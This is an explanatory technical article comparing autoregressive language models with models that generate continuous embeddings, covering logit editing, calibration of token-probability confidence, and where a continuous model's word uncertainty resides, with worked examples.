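# Token confidence, logit control and transparency in language models that generate continuous embeddings

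## What changes when a language model generates vectors instead of tokens?

A language model is a neural network that generates text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of a current model typically contains between 32,000 and 256,000 tokens (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*). Nearly all models in wide use are autoregressive, meaning that they write from left to right, one token at a time. At each position, they compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A smaller group of models generates continuous vectors, which are lists of real numbers, and turns these into tokens later. Work on these models has been active again since early 2026, after some dormant years.

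Developers use a model's explicit token probabilities as a rough measure of its confidence and edit them to control its output. A model that generates vectors may have no such probabilities, or may have ones that mean something different, depending on design details that the label "continuous" doesn't specify.

### One next-token step

Give an autoregressive model the words "She put the kettle" and it outputs one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary: presumably a high one for "on" and a low one for "galaxy". Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

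p_i = exp(l_i) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The sampling program draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

The same numbers also give the probability of a whole text. By the chain rule, which Dieleman, Sartran and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous diffusion for categorical data*, set out as the basis of autoregressive modelling, the probability of a sequence is a product of next-token probabilities:

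p(x_1, …, x_N) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_N | x_1, …, x_{N−1})

If three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their joint probability is the product, exactly 0.01. This requires no extra computation from the network, because each factor is a softmax output that it already computes.

Token-by-token generation relies on two conditions. Each step has a finite list of possible outcomes, so a softmax can cover all of them, and each step starts from tokens that are already final. Continuous models drop one or both of these conditions, and much of the difference between the designs depends on which they drop.

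Any language model first converts each token into its embedding, a vector that stands for that token, and from then on the network handles only real numbers. Dieleman (2026), an early contributor to the field, points out in the survey *Continuous diffusion language models* that this is as true of autoregressive models as of continuous ones. The two differ in what the network passes from one step to the next. An autoregressive model passes a single token, sampled from a distribution over perhaps 100,000, and no later step can change that choice. A continuous model passes a vector, which can lie somewhere between the embeddings of "tea" and "coffee" for as long as the process runs.

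### From noise to text

Most continuous language models borrow their method from image generators. During training, noise gradually drowns real data and a network learns to undo the damage; during generation, the network starts from pure noise and works backwards. Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ELF*, use a particularly simple version. (ELF stands for Embedded Language Flows, a model from MIT.) They take the vectors x that represent a real text, draw random Gaussian noise of the same shape, and mix the two:

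z_t = t x + (1 − t) noise

The mixture goes from all noise at t = 0 to all text at t = 1. The network, or denoiser, predicts x from z_t and t. Training penalises the squared distance between the prediction and the true x, so when many different texts could lie behind the same noisy vectors, the prediction with the smallest expected error is their average. Early in the process, the denoiser's output is therefore typically a blend that corresponds to no text.

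Generation needs a direction to move in. Differentiating the formula with respect to t gives x − noise. The noise behind a given z_t is unknown at that point, but solving the formula for it and substituting gives (x − z_t) / (1 − t), in which the denoiser's prediction can stand in for x. The whole procedure then fits in a few lines:

```
z = gaussian_noise(positions, dimensions)
for t, t_next in schedule:              # t runs from 0 to 1
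    x_hat = denoiser(z, t)              # prediction of the clean vectors
    z = z + (t_next - t) * (x_hat - z) / (1 - t)
tokens = readout(z)                     # vectors to tokens
```

Each step updates all positions at once. With four equal steps, the loop moves z a quarter of the way to the first prediction, a third of the way to the second, half of the way to the third and all the way to the fourth, so later predictions can override earlier ones. Real schedules use more steps (Hu and colleagues used 32 to 64 for most of their main results, and 1,024 for mathematics problems) and seldom space them evenly. Token embeddings lie far apart, so a little signal is enough to distinguish them. *Continuous Diffusion Rivals Discrete in Language Modeling*, a blog post by the developers of LangFlow, another 2026 model, reports that with evenly spread noise levels the training loss was close to zero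 everywhere beyond t = 0.2. The wording is almost entirely determined in the first fifth of the path, so LangFlow's developers concentrate their steps there.

Some papers reverse the direction of time, with noise at t = 1, and some add a little fresh noise at every step. Some call the process diffusion and others call it flow matching. *LangFlow* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the two terms interchangeably, since with Gaussian starting noise both lead to the same deterministic path.

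In the loop above, each step depends only on the current z, and the previous prediction x_hat is discarded. Self-conditioning feeds that prediction back to the denoiser as an extra input, so the network can revise a draft instead of starting over. During training, developers supply a prediction in some examples (half of them in ELF) and leave the input blank in the rest. Dieleman reports that almost everyone uses self-conditioning because it improves quality so much, although it breaks an assumption behind the standard sampling mathematics and nobody is quite sure why it helps text so much more than images or sound. The measured size of the effect varies. *Likelihood-Based Diffusion Language Models* (Gulrajani and Hashimoto, 2023) reports an ablation in which removing self-conditioning raised the loss only from 3.89 to 3.98, while fixing the embeddings in advance raised it to 4.54. Self-conditioning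 also means that anyone trying to follow what the model does has to track both the noisy vectors and the last prediction from step to step, and neither is text.

### How much contact the designs keep with the vocabulary

The pseudocode leaves open how the denoiser arrives at x_hat. In CDCD, the 2022 system of Dieleman and colleagues, it does so by way of the vocabulary. At every step, and for every position, the network outputs a full set of logits. A softmax turns them into probabilities, and these serve as weights in an average of the token embeddings e_i:

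x_hat = Σ_i p_i e_i

If the probabilities are 0.7 for "tea" and 0.3 for "coffee", x_hat is the weighted average of the two embeddings, so it lies nearer to "tea". The vectors z move part of the way towards x_hat, and the cycle repeats. The program picks actual tokens only after the last step. Plaid, Gulrajani and Hashimoto's model, works the same way because a network that predicts vectors directly has to memorise every embedding to high precision, which wastes capacity. Without the averaging, Plaid's loss rose from 3.89 to 4.25.

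LangFlow also belongs to this group. It trains its network with cross-entropy, the standard loss for next-token prediction, and shows that the best possible output at each position is the true probability of each token given the current noisy vectors. The per-step numbers are therefore real probabilities over a finite list of tokens. However, they are not the factors of the chain rule, because each one depends on a half-noisy state of the entire passage and not on final tokens. Multiplying them across positions does not give the probability of the text either, because each position gets its own distribution, which does not account for what the other tokens turn out to be.

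*Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Sigma, the largest model of this type, which comes in versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, and its embeddings have 16 dimensions. At each step, the denoiser computes 131,072 probabilities per position and uses them to average the token embeddings into one vector of 16 numbers. Many different distributions produce the same vector, so nobody can recover the distribution from the vector alone. Someone who runs the model can record the distribution at each step, but someone who receives only the vectors would need the network to compute it again.

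Sigma differs from the simple loop in two other ways. First, it denoises text in blocks of 32 tokens rather than all at once. Each block starts as noise and goes through the denoising steps while the network attends to all the text before it. The program then picks the most probable token at each position, and those 32 tokens become fixed context for the next block. Second, Sigma has another stream through the same network that does ordinary next-token prediction, with its own output head. Yang and colleagues added this stream to stabilise training, but it can also generate text by itself, which makes Sigma partly a mixed design. They started from the weights of a trained autoregressive model, and the parts specific to diffusion account for less than 1% of the parameters. A network that had learned to predict tokens therefore needed few new parameters to denoise vectors, as one would expect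 if both kinds of model are continuous inside.

ELF's denoiser predicts vectors directly and computes no logits until the final step, t = 1. At that step, an input flag switches the same network from "denoise" to "decode", one more matrix turns its output into logits, and the program takes the highest-scoring token at each position. Before then, there is no finite list of outcomes and no fixed token to condition on. Hu and colleagues devote 80% of training to denoising and 20% to decoding.

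This partly results from the vectors they chose. ELF's embeddings come from a pretrained text encoder and depend on context, so "bank" has one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". These contextual embeddings worked better than context-free ones in the team's comparisons. But the averaging trick needs a table with one fixed vector per token, and Dieleman notes that this requirement makes CDCD's way of predicting vocabulary probabilities incompatible with contextual embeddings.

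Hu and colleagues also surveyed 30 continuous models, including their own, and found that most train intermediate states against token targets. The main exceptions besides ELF are latent diffusion models, which denoise the output of a text encoder and pass the result to a separate decoder. The survey does not show which models have a distribution to read during generation, because a model can use token targets in its training loss and still predict plain vectors when it runs. Dieleman's impression is that most models in the literature predict directly in embedding space.

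CALM, from Shao and colleagues at Tencent, is autoregressive, but each step generates a vector that represents four tokens. A small autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses each group of four tokens into 128 numbers and can restore more than 99.9% of the tokens from them. Ten numbers would be enough for that, but such a compact code proved brittle because a slight error in the vector could decode to unrelated text. Shao and colleagues therefore trained the autoencoder with noise and spare dimensions. To generate text, a transformer reads the text so far, a small output network combines the result with random noise to produce the next vector in a single pass, and the autoencoder's decoder turns the vector into four tokens. The model then takes those tokens as input. Performance suffered when Shao and colleagues fed back the vectors instead.

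CALM thus always starts from final tokens, as an ordinary model does, but it has no finite list of possible next outputs. The next vector could be any point in a 128-dimensional space, so a softmax cannot assign a probability to each option. Treating every group of four tokens as one entry in a giant vocabulary would not help, since even a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens allows 2^60 such groups, more than a billion billion. The model can draw samples but cannot compute the probability of any of them. The decoder computes logits over the vocabulary, but these indicate which tokens a given vector stands for, not how likely the model was to produce that vector.

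### Discrete diffusion, the nearest relative

Discrete diffusion models corrupt text by replacing tokens with either a blank "mask" token or random tokens, and learn to restore the original. At every step they compute a vocabulary distribution for each position, much as CDCD does, but they then draw tokens from it and use those tokens, along with any remaining masks, as the input to the next step. In 2022, Dieleman and colleagues pointed out that a model that can represent only a definite token or a blank has to settle parts of a text early, and that the resulting inconsistencies are hard to repair. Models that use random tokens instead of masks are less prone to this problem because they can keep revising.

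| Design | Vocabulary distribution while generating | What the next step receives | When tokens become final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | Every step, given final tokens | A token | After every step |
| Masked discrete diffusion | Every step, given partly masked text | Tokens and masks | A few at a time |
| CDCD, Plaid, LangFlow | Every step, given noisy vectors | Vectors | After the last step |
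| Nemotron-Labs-Sigma | Every step, given noisy vectors and earlier blocks | Vectors within a block, tokens between blocks | Every 32 tokens |
| ELF | Last step only | Vectors | After the last step |
| CALM | None for the vector itself | Four tokens | After every vector |

Drawing several tokens in the same step causes a second problem, which explains much of the recent interest in vectors. Discrete diffusion models draw simultaneous tokens independently. Suppose a two-word dessert is equally likely to be "ice cream" or "apple pie". Even if the distribution at each position is correct, independent draws produce "ice pie" or "apple cream" half of the time. More steps avoid the problem because the second word can then depend on the first. Fewer steps make it worse, and with a single step, every token in the text is drawn independently. A continuous model avoids this limit because its starting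 noise differs from run to run, and a deterministic path from that noise can determine both words together, leading to "ice cream" in one run and "apple pie" in another. In principle, a single step could do this, although such a large jump is hard for a network of limited size to learn.

### From 2022 to 2026

The first text diffusion models, in 2021, were discrete. Diffusion-LM introduced Gaussian noise on word embeddings in 2022, and CDCD and several others followed within the year, drawing on the many techniques already developed for continuous diffusion of images. After 2023, almost all new work on text diffusion was discrete. Dieleman speculates that this was because ChatGPT had shifted attention from theoretical elegance to raw performance, and because the first scaling results for continuous models looked bad. Gulrajani and Hashimoto had found that their continuous model, Plaid, improved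 with more computation at about the same rate as autoregressive models but needed 64 times as much to reach the same loss. Their largest model, with a billion parameters, beat a version of GPT-2 with 124 million. Discrete models meanwhile closed most of the gap with autoregressive models, and LangFlow notes that they did so by becoming more like them.

The revival came in 2026, and Dieleman attributes it above all to few-step generation. Image researchers had developed flow maps, networks that learn to jump most or all of the way from noise to data, and early in the year three groups adapted them to discrete data such as text. According to *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the adapted versions can generate in one step or a few. Better training recipes also helped. In May, Yang, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Continuous Diffusion Scales Competitively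 with Discrete Diffusion for Language*, rebuilt Plaid on a modern architecture and cut its compute disadvantage from 64-fold to 20-fold. Sigma followed in October at 3 and 8 billion parameters. Its developers believe it is the first continuous model of that size to be trained for likelihood, although earlier projects had fitted continuous diffusion to existing models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested it against a closely matched discrete model. On six mathematics and coding benchmarks, the 8-billion version averaged 71.2%, against 70.2% for the discrete model and 69.8% for the autoregressive model that supplied its starting weights. A distilled version needed only 8 passes through the network per block of 32 tokens to match the 256-step original on two of three benchmarks. After instruction tuning, Sigma lost its lead, averaging 59.1% over ten benchmarks, against 59.9% for the discrete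 model and 62.8% for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary autoregressive model of similar size.

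## What are token probabilities and logits used for, and how far can they be trusted?

An ordinary autoregressive model is the baseline for judging what a continuous one loses. Editing its logits is simple arithmetic with a predictable effect on its token probabilities. How well those probabilities measure confidence has to be tested, and in recent models they are often badly miscalibrated.

### Editing the distribution before the draw

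Suppose a model has written "She poured herself a cup of" and only five tokens can follow. The table gives each token's logit, its softmax probability, and its probability after each of the usual edits.

| Token | Logit | Unedited | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.9 | Bias of +2 on "milk" | Ban on "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 3 | 0.636 | 0.865 | 0.429 | 0.665 | 0.411 | 0 |
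| coffee | 2 | 0.234 | 0.117 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.151 | 0.644 |
| milk | 1 | 0.086 | 0.016 | 0.158 | 0.090 | 0.411 | 0.237 |
| water | 0 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.096 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.087 |
| petrol | −1 | 0.012 | 0.0003 | 0.058 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.032 |

Temperature divides every logit by the same number before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between logits, so "tea" gains at the expense of everything else. A temperature of 2 halves the gaps, and "petrol" becomes five times as likely. The ranking of the tokens never changes. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports that, across temperatures from 0.5 to 5, the share of valid outputs held steady up to 1.5 for most models and collapsed above that. People usually set the temperature by hand to make text more or less varied, but it controls variety only crudely. *The Well-Tempered Classifier*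 (2026) cites an experiment in which temperature correlated only very weakly with creativity.

Top-p truncation sorts the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose total reaches p, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Here, with p = 0.9, "tea" and "coffee" total only 0.870, so the method also keeps "milk" and drops the other two tokens.

A logit bias adds a constant to one token's logit. Adding 2 multiplies that token's odds against every other token by e², or about 7.4, which would make "milk", with an initial probability of 0.086, as likely as "tea". A ban sets the logit to minus infinity, so its exponential is zero. The freed probability goes to the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, so banning "tea" makes "petrol" nearly three times as likely.

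Of these operations, only the ban guarantees that a token the developer has chosen will not appear at that position. Top-p also excludes tokens, but the model's distribution determines which ones, and a flatter distribution would have kept "petrol". A finite bias changes the odds but does not guarantee the outcome. Neither does temperature, except at zero, where the program always takes the top token. To force a token, a developer has to ban all the others.

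Banning a token does not ban the word or idea it expresses. If the token "tea" is banned, the model can still write "Tea", build the word from smaller tokens, or mention Earl Grey instead. More elaborate controls, such as grammar constraints and watermarks, also work by banning some tokens and adjusting the probabilities of others, at every step and over the whole vocabulary.

### Reading confidence from the same numbers

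The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the chosen token, such as 0.636 for "tea". Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the options:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

The unedited distribution has an entropy of 1.00, against a maximum of 1.61 if all five tokens were equally likely. At temperature 0.5, the entropy falls to 0.46, although the model itself has not changed. Anyone reporting a confidence value therefore has to say whether it was measured before or after the edits.

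By the chain rule, an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.36. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.95 here. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that sequence probability is the only confidence signal a language model has by construction. Confidence in words, such as "I am 80% sure", has to be requested.

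An error detector compares the model's confidence in an answer with a threshold. A system might give the answer if its confidence is 0.95 or above, and otherwise abstain or pass the question to a person. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists other responses to low confidence, such as retrieving evidence, calling a tool or asking the user to clarify. These uses all depend on wrong answers having lower confidence than right ones.

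The usual test is calibration: among answers with a confidence of 0.7, about 70% should be right. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between the mean confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

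Suppose a model gives 20 answers:

| Bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Right | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| Middle | 6 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| High | 10 | 0.95 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.205, so the confidence is off by about 20 percentage points on average. This result depends on the choice of bins. With all 20 answers in a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.705, the accuracy is 0.60, and the ECE falls to 0.105, because the model's underconfidence on four answers cancels part of its overconfidence on the rest. The ECE would even be zero if every answer had a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy, here 0.60, but those scores would be useless for deciding which answers to trust.

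Many papers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) uses an example with two answers to show that calibration and ranking are independent. If the wrong answer has a confidence of 0.9 and the right one 0.99, the ranking is perfect but the calibration is very poor. Such a model's confidence can still be used to decide when to abstain, but finding the right threshold requires labelled examples, and a confidence of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right.

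Developers of leading models publish little about any of this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The evidence below comes mostly from fairly small open-weight models.

### Probable wording and true claims

Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching text, and no term in the objective measures whether that text is true. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) concludes from this that a highly probable sequence is typical but not necessarily correct.

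The probability of a wording can also be much lower than the model's confidence in the claim. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all give the same answer. If a model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, it will name Paris at least 95% of the time, but no single wording has a probability above 0.5. Probability is also split when a question has several good answers. A model asked for a prime number below ten might give 2, 3, 5 and 7 a probability of 0.25 each, even though all four are correct.

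Another problem is that each token probability is conditional on the preceding text, even if that text is false. After "The capital of Australia is Sydney, which is famous for its opera", the token "house" probably gets a probability close to 1. That is a good prediction, but it isn't evidence for the false claim that Sydney is the capital.

Some models are surprisingly well calibrated on the meaning of their answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models, which have had only the initial training on text, were well calibrated when they answered directly.

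Their explanation starts from the training loss. Suppose a base model is 70% confident on some set of questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of its most likely answer would reduce the loss, so training should already have made that change if it was easy to learn. It is easy only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will give. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no improvements of this kind left. They assume that training finds all the easy ones, and have partial theoretical support and good experimental results for this assumption.

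### What post-training does to calibration

Few people use base models. Developers turn them into assistants through post-training, which usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning or preference optimisation. Fine-tuning on examples uses the same loss as the initial training. The other methods push the model towards answers that score well or that people prefer, so the argument about the loss no longer applies.

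Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and to the post-trained version of each. They used the geometric mean of each answer's token probabilities as its confidence. After post-training, the expected calibration error of LLaMA-3.1-8B rose from 0.018 to 0.262. Wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common, rising from 50 to 1,768 in the worst case, Qwen3-8B.

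Part of that increase arises because post-trained models are more confident about everything, including their right answers. For someone who relies on a confidence threshold, the share of answers above it that are right is more useful. Calculated from Huang and colleagues' counts, this share was 96% to 97% for the base models and 74% to 89% after post-training. A threshold of 0.95 was therefore roughly accurate before post-training, but afterwards about a tenth to a quarter of the answers above it were wrong. Sampling again helped little, since 68% of the confident errors came back as the same false answer.

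Huang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the new weights from that of the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation. They gave three of the post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models. Confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, and Huang and colleagues conclude that the weights cause most of the problem. But removing the template eliminated about half of the additional confident errors in Mistral-7B, two thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B, which suggests that the template, which nearly everyone uses with these models, matters as well as the weights.

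Calibration seems to depend heavily on the type of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B and found that the base model and the version with only supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, while the version that also had preference optimisation was badly overconfident. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a Qwen3-4B model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it further in different ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning brought the ECE to 0.034, with an AUROC of 0.879, whereas more reinforcement learning left the ECE at 0.135. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore restore calibration, at least on the tasks it covers.

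### Repair with a single temperature

Adjusting the temperature can correct a model's confidence and takes less computation than changing its weights. The method uses a set of questions with known answers to find the temperature that gives the right answers the highest probability overall. If a model is overconfident, the best temperature is above 1. In the example with the cup, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "tea" from 0.636 to 0.429, which would be an improvement if such predictions were correct 43% of the time. The top answer stays the same, so a system that always picks it remains equally accurate.

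Fitting a single temperature can work well on short answers. Lamb and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the factual questions in Natural Questions, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.356 to 0.057. They based confidence on ten sampled answers grouped by meaning, and used a version of ECE with equal numbers of answers in each bin. Two more flexible methods, with separate adjustments for each position or each vocabulary token, reduced the error only to 0.149 and 0.168. Lamb and colleagues suspect that these methods use their extra flexibility to fit filler words. On SQuAD, where the prompt includes the passage containing the answer, the model was already well calibrated, with an error of 0.047, and fitting a temperature changed little.

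The main weakness is that a temperature suits the kind of question on which it was fitted. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four post-trained models on multiple-choice questions. They fitted the temperature once on similar questions and once on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. The table gives the ECE:

| Model | No fitted temperature | Fitted on similar questions | Fitted on Alpaca |
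|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

Fitting the temperature on similar questions improved all four models, but fitting it on Alpaca left two of them worse than with no fitting. A general-purpose assistant has no single domain on which to fit its temperature.

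### Long reasoning

Sequence probability is a poor measure of confidence, even in principle, for the many current models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Most tokens in a derivation, such as connecting words, copied numbers and the second half of an equation, are nearly certain. If 1,000 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, their geometric mean is 0.990. If one decisive step instead has a probability of 0.2, the mean drops only to 0.988, a change too small for any threshold to catch. The plain product is also a poor measure because it is already about 0.00004 without the doubtful step.

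*Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems. Three standard confidence scores based on the full sequence had average calibration errors of 32.7% to 42.4%. The researchers also had a second, smaller model compute its own next-token distributions for the same text, and counted the tokens where the two models disagreed strongly. Their confidence score starts at 0.95 and drops by 0.09 for each such token, to a minimum of 0.05. This crude score had an average calibration error of 13.0%.

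With mean token probability as its confidence score, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 45.3% on a set where it solved 76% of the problems and 44.7% on one where it solved 13%. Because the score is always close to 0.95, the error should be far larger on the harder set. Li and colleagues computed the error from repeated subsamples, which seem to have contained about as many right as wrong solutions. If so, the error on the full sets would be nearer 20 points for the easy one and 80 for the hard one.

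The probabilities were also better at ranking than at calibration. The standard scores had an AUROC of about 0.73, and the count of disagreements did only slightly better, at 0.75. Combining the count with the mean token probability raised the AUROC to 0.81 with almost the same calibration error, so the probabilities contain useful information about which solutions are right. Li and colleagues compared their method with raw scores, and fitting those scores to labelled examples might have closed part of the gap.

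Reading only the probability of the final answer doesn't solve the problem. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that after a chain of reasoning, nearly all answer tokens had probabilities extremely close to 1, whether right or wrong. This is probably because the reasoning has usually settled the answer by then, and the model only has to copy it out. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers seems to increase overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), all the models tested on competition mathematics had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 0.3, and their overconfidence grew during such training.

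### Who can see the numbers

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record every logit and change it before sampling. Customers of commercial models can use only what the provider offers, which differs between models and changes over time. Many interfaces return only text, or text with the log-probabilities of a few top tokens at each position. The log-probabilities of the chosen tokens are enough to compute the probability of an answer, but exact entropy requires the whole distribution. Customers can ban or bias tokens only if the provider supports it.

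When a model's logits are hidden, outsiders can partly make up for it by scoring the finished text with their own models. Li and colleagues did this for DeepSeek-V3.2, treating its logits as if they were hidden. They ran two small Qwen2.5 models over its solutions to competition problems and counted the tokens on which the two disagreed. The calibration error was between 9% and 13%.

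## Where does the model's uncertainty about a word go?

An autoregressive model computes the probability of every possible next token before drawing one, so logging the softmax records those probabilities whichever token is drawn. In a continuous model, the starting noise and any noise the sampler adds during generation determine which words the vectors will represent. The choice is usually almost settled by the time the final softmax turns a finished vector into a token. The final distribution therefore mostly shows how clearly the vector identifies a token, and it can give an arbitrary choice a probability close to 1.

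### The two factors in a text's probability

Write x for a text and z for the finished vectors. The probability that the model outputs x is

p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

p(z) describes how often generation ends at each possible z, and p(x | z) is the probability that the readout turns that z into x. The integral adds up the product of the two over every z where generation might end. A single run ends at one z, and the final softmax gives p(x | z) only for that z. Most of the model's preference between words comes from p(z), which ordinary generation never computes.

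*What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (Du and Ma, 2026) makes a similar distinction for ELF. The denoiser and sampler move a state to a decodable region, and the decoder picks tokens there. Even a perfect decoder can't show how often the sampler would have ended up somewhere else.

### A worked example with one word

Suppose a text consists of one word, which should be token A with probability 0.7 and token B with probability 0.3, and a perfectly trained model has learned this. A's embedding is the number +1 and B's is −1. The noisy vector is then also a single number,

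z = a e + s · noise, with a² + s² = 1

where e is the embedding and the noise is standard Gaussian. Generation runs from a = 0, where z is pure noise, to a = 1, where z is an embedding. Sigma mixes text and noise by the same rule.

By Bayes' rule, the odds of A against B given z are the original odds times the ratio of two Gaussian densities:

P(A | z) / P(B | z) = (0.7 / 0.3) · exp(−(z − a)² / 2s²) / exp(−(z + a)² / 2s²)

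When the squares are multiplied out, only the cross terms survive, and the right-hand side becomes (7/3) · exp(2az/s²). Turning odds into a probability gives

P(A | z) = sigmoid(2az/s² + ln(7/3))

where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)). An ideal denoiser's softmax would output exactly this at each step. The table follows one run of an ideal deterministic sampler, which adds no noise after the start.

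| a | z | P(A given z) | P(B given z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | −0.73 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.6 | −0.60 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 | −0.60 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 0.9 | −0.73 | 0.002 | 0.998 |
| 0.95 | −0.82 | below 0.000001 | above 0.999999 |

In the third row, for instance, 2az/s² is 2 × 0.6 × (−0.6) / 0.64 = −1.125. Adding ln(7/3), or 0.847, gives −0.278, and the sigmoid of that is 0.43.

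Someone who logged only the last row would conclude that the model was almost certain of B, although it gives B a probability of 30%. An error detector with a threshold of 0.95 would accept the answer in every run, whichever token came out.

The starting noise determines whether a run ends in A or B. In one dimension, deterministic paths cannot cross, and an ideal sampler has to send 30% of runs to B, so these must be the 30% with the lowest starting values. Runs that start below −0.52 end in B, and the rest end in A. The starting noise thus serves the same purpose as the random number that an autoregressive program draws after its softmax. In the integral, p(x | z) is practically 0 or 1 wherever a run can end, and the 0.7 and 0.3 come from p(z), as the shares of runs that end near +1 and near −1.

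### What the probabilities along the way mean

Inside the sigmoid, the constant ln(7/3) ≈ 0.847 is the model's preference before it has any evidence from z, and 2az/s² is the evidence from the noisy vector z. The factor 2a/s² that multiplies z grows from 0 at the start to 1.9 at a = 0.6, 19 at a = 0.95 and about 100 at a = 0.99, so by the end the preference has little effect.

Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, give the general form for a whole vocabulary:

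p_v = ω_v K_v / Σ_u ω_u K_u

Here K_v measures how well the noisy vector matches the embedding of token v, and ω_v is a weight the network computes from context. *Unlocking Continuous Diffusion Language Models via Discrete Stochastic Localization* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for embeddings of equal length. The distribution is broad while the vector is noisy and narrows to one token as the noise falls.

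Jiang and colleagues' model computes the two parts separately before combining them, which suggests a way to recover the preference. In the one-word example, dropping the match K would leave 0.7 and 0.3 at every step. In a longer text, the weights of a perfectly trained network would be the probabilities of each token given the noisy vectors at all the other positions. These weights are more informative than the final softmax, but by the final step the same run has also settled the other positions, which may leave only one word that fits.

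With an ideal denoiser and an exact stochastic sampler, which adds the right amount of fresh noise at each step, P(A | z) averages 0.7 across many runs at every step. It starts at 0.7 in every run and ends close to 1 in 70% of runs and close to 0 in the other 30%. The average stays at 0.7 because of the law of total expectation, by which averaging a conditional probability over all possible values of the condition gives the unconditional probability.

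A stronger version holds from each step to the next. In *Consistent Diffusion Models*, a paper on image generation, Daras, Dimakis and colleagues (2023) show that an ideal denoiser's current prediction equals the average of its later predictions over all the ways the stochastic sampler might continue. A process with this property is called a martingale. *Entropy-Based Dimension-Free Convergence and Loss-Adaptive Schedules for Diffusion Models* (2026) derives the same property from the noising process. In the example, the denoiser's prediction is 2P(A | z) − 1, so P(A | z) also has this property. From z = −0.6 at a = 0.6, 43% of stochastic continuations would end in A.

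Variance shows how much of the uncertainty is still visible at each point. The total variance of the choice is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. This is always the sum of the average of P(1 − P) within runs and the variance of P between runs, where P is short for P(A | z). At the start, all of the variance is within runs. At a = 0.6, about 0.135 is still within runs and 0.075 is between runs. At the end, all 0.21 is between runs and can be seen only by generating again.

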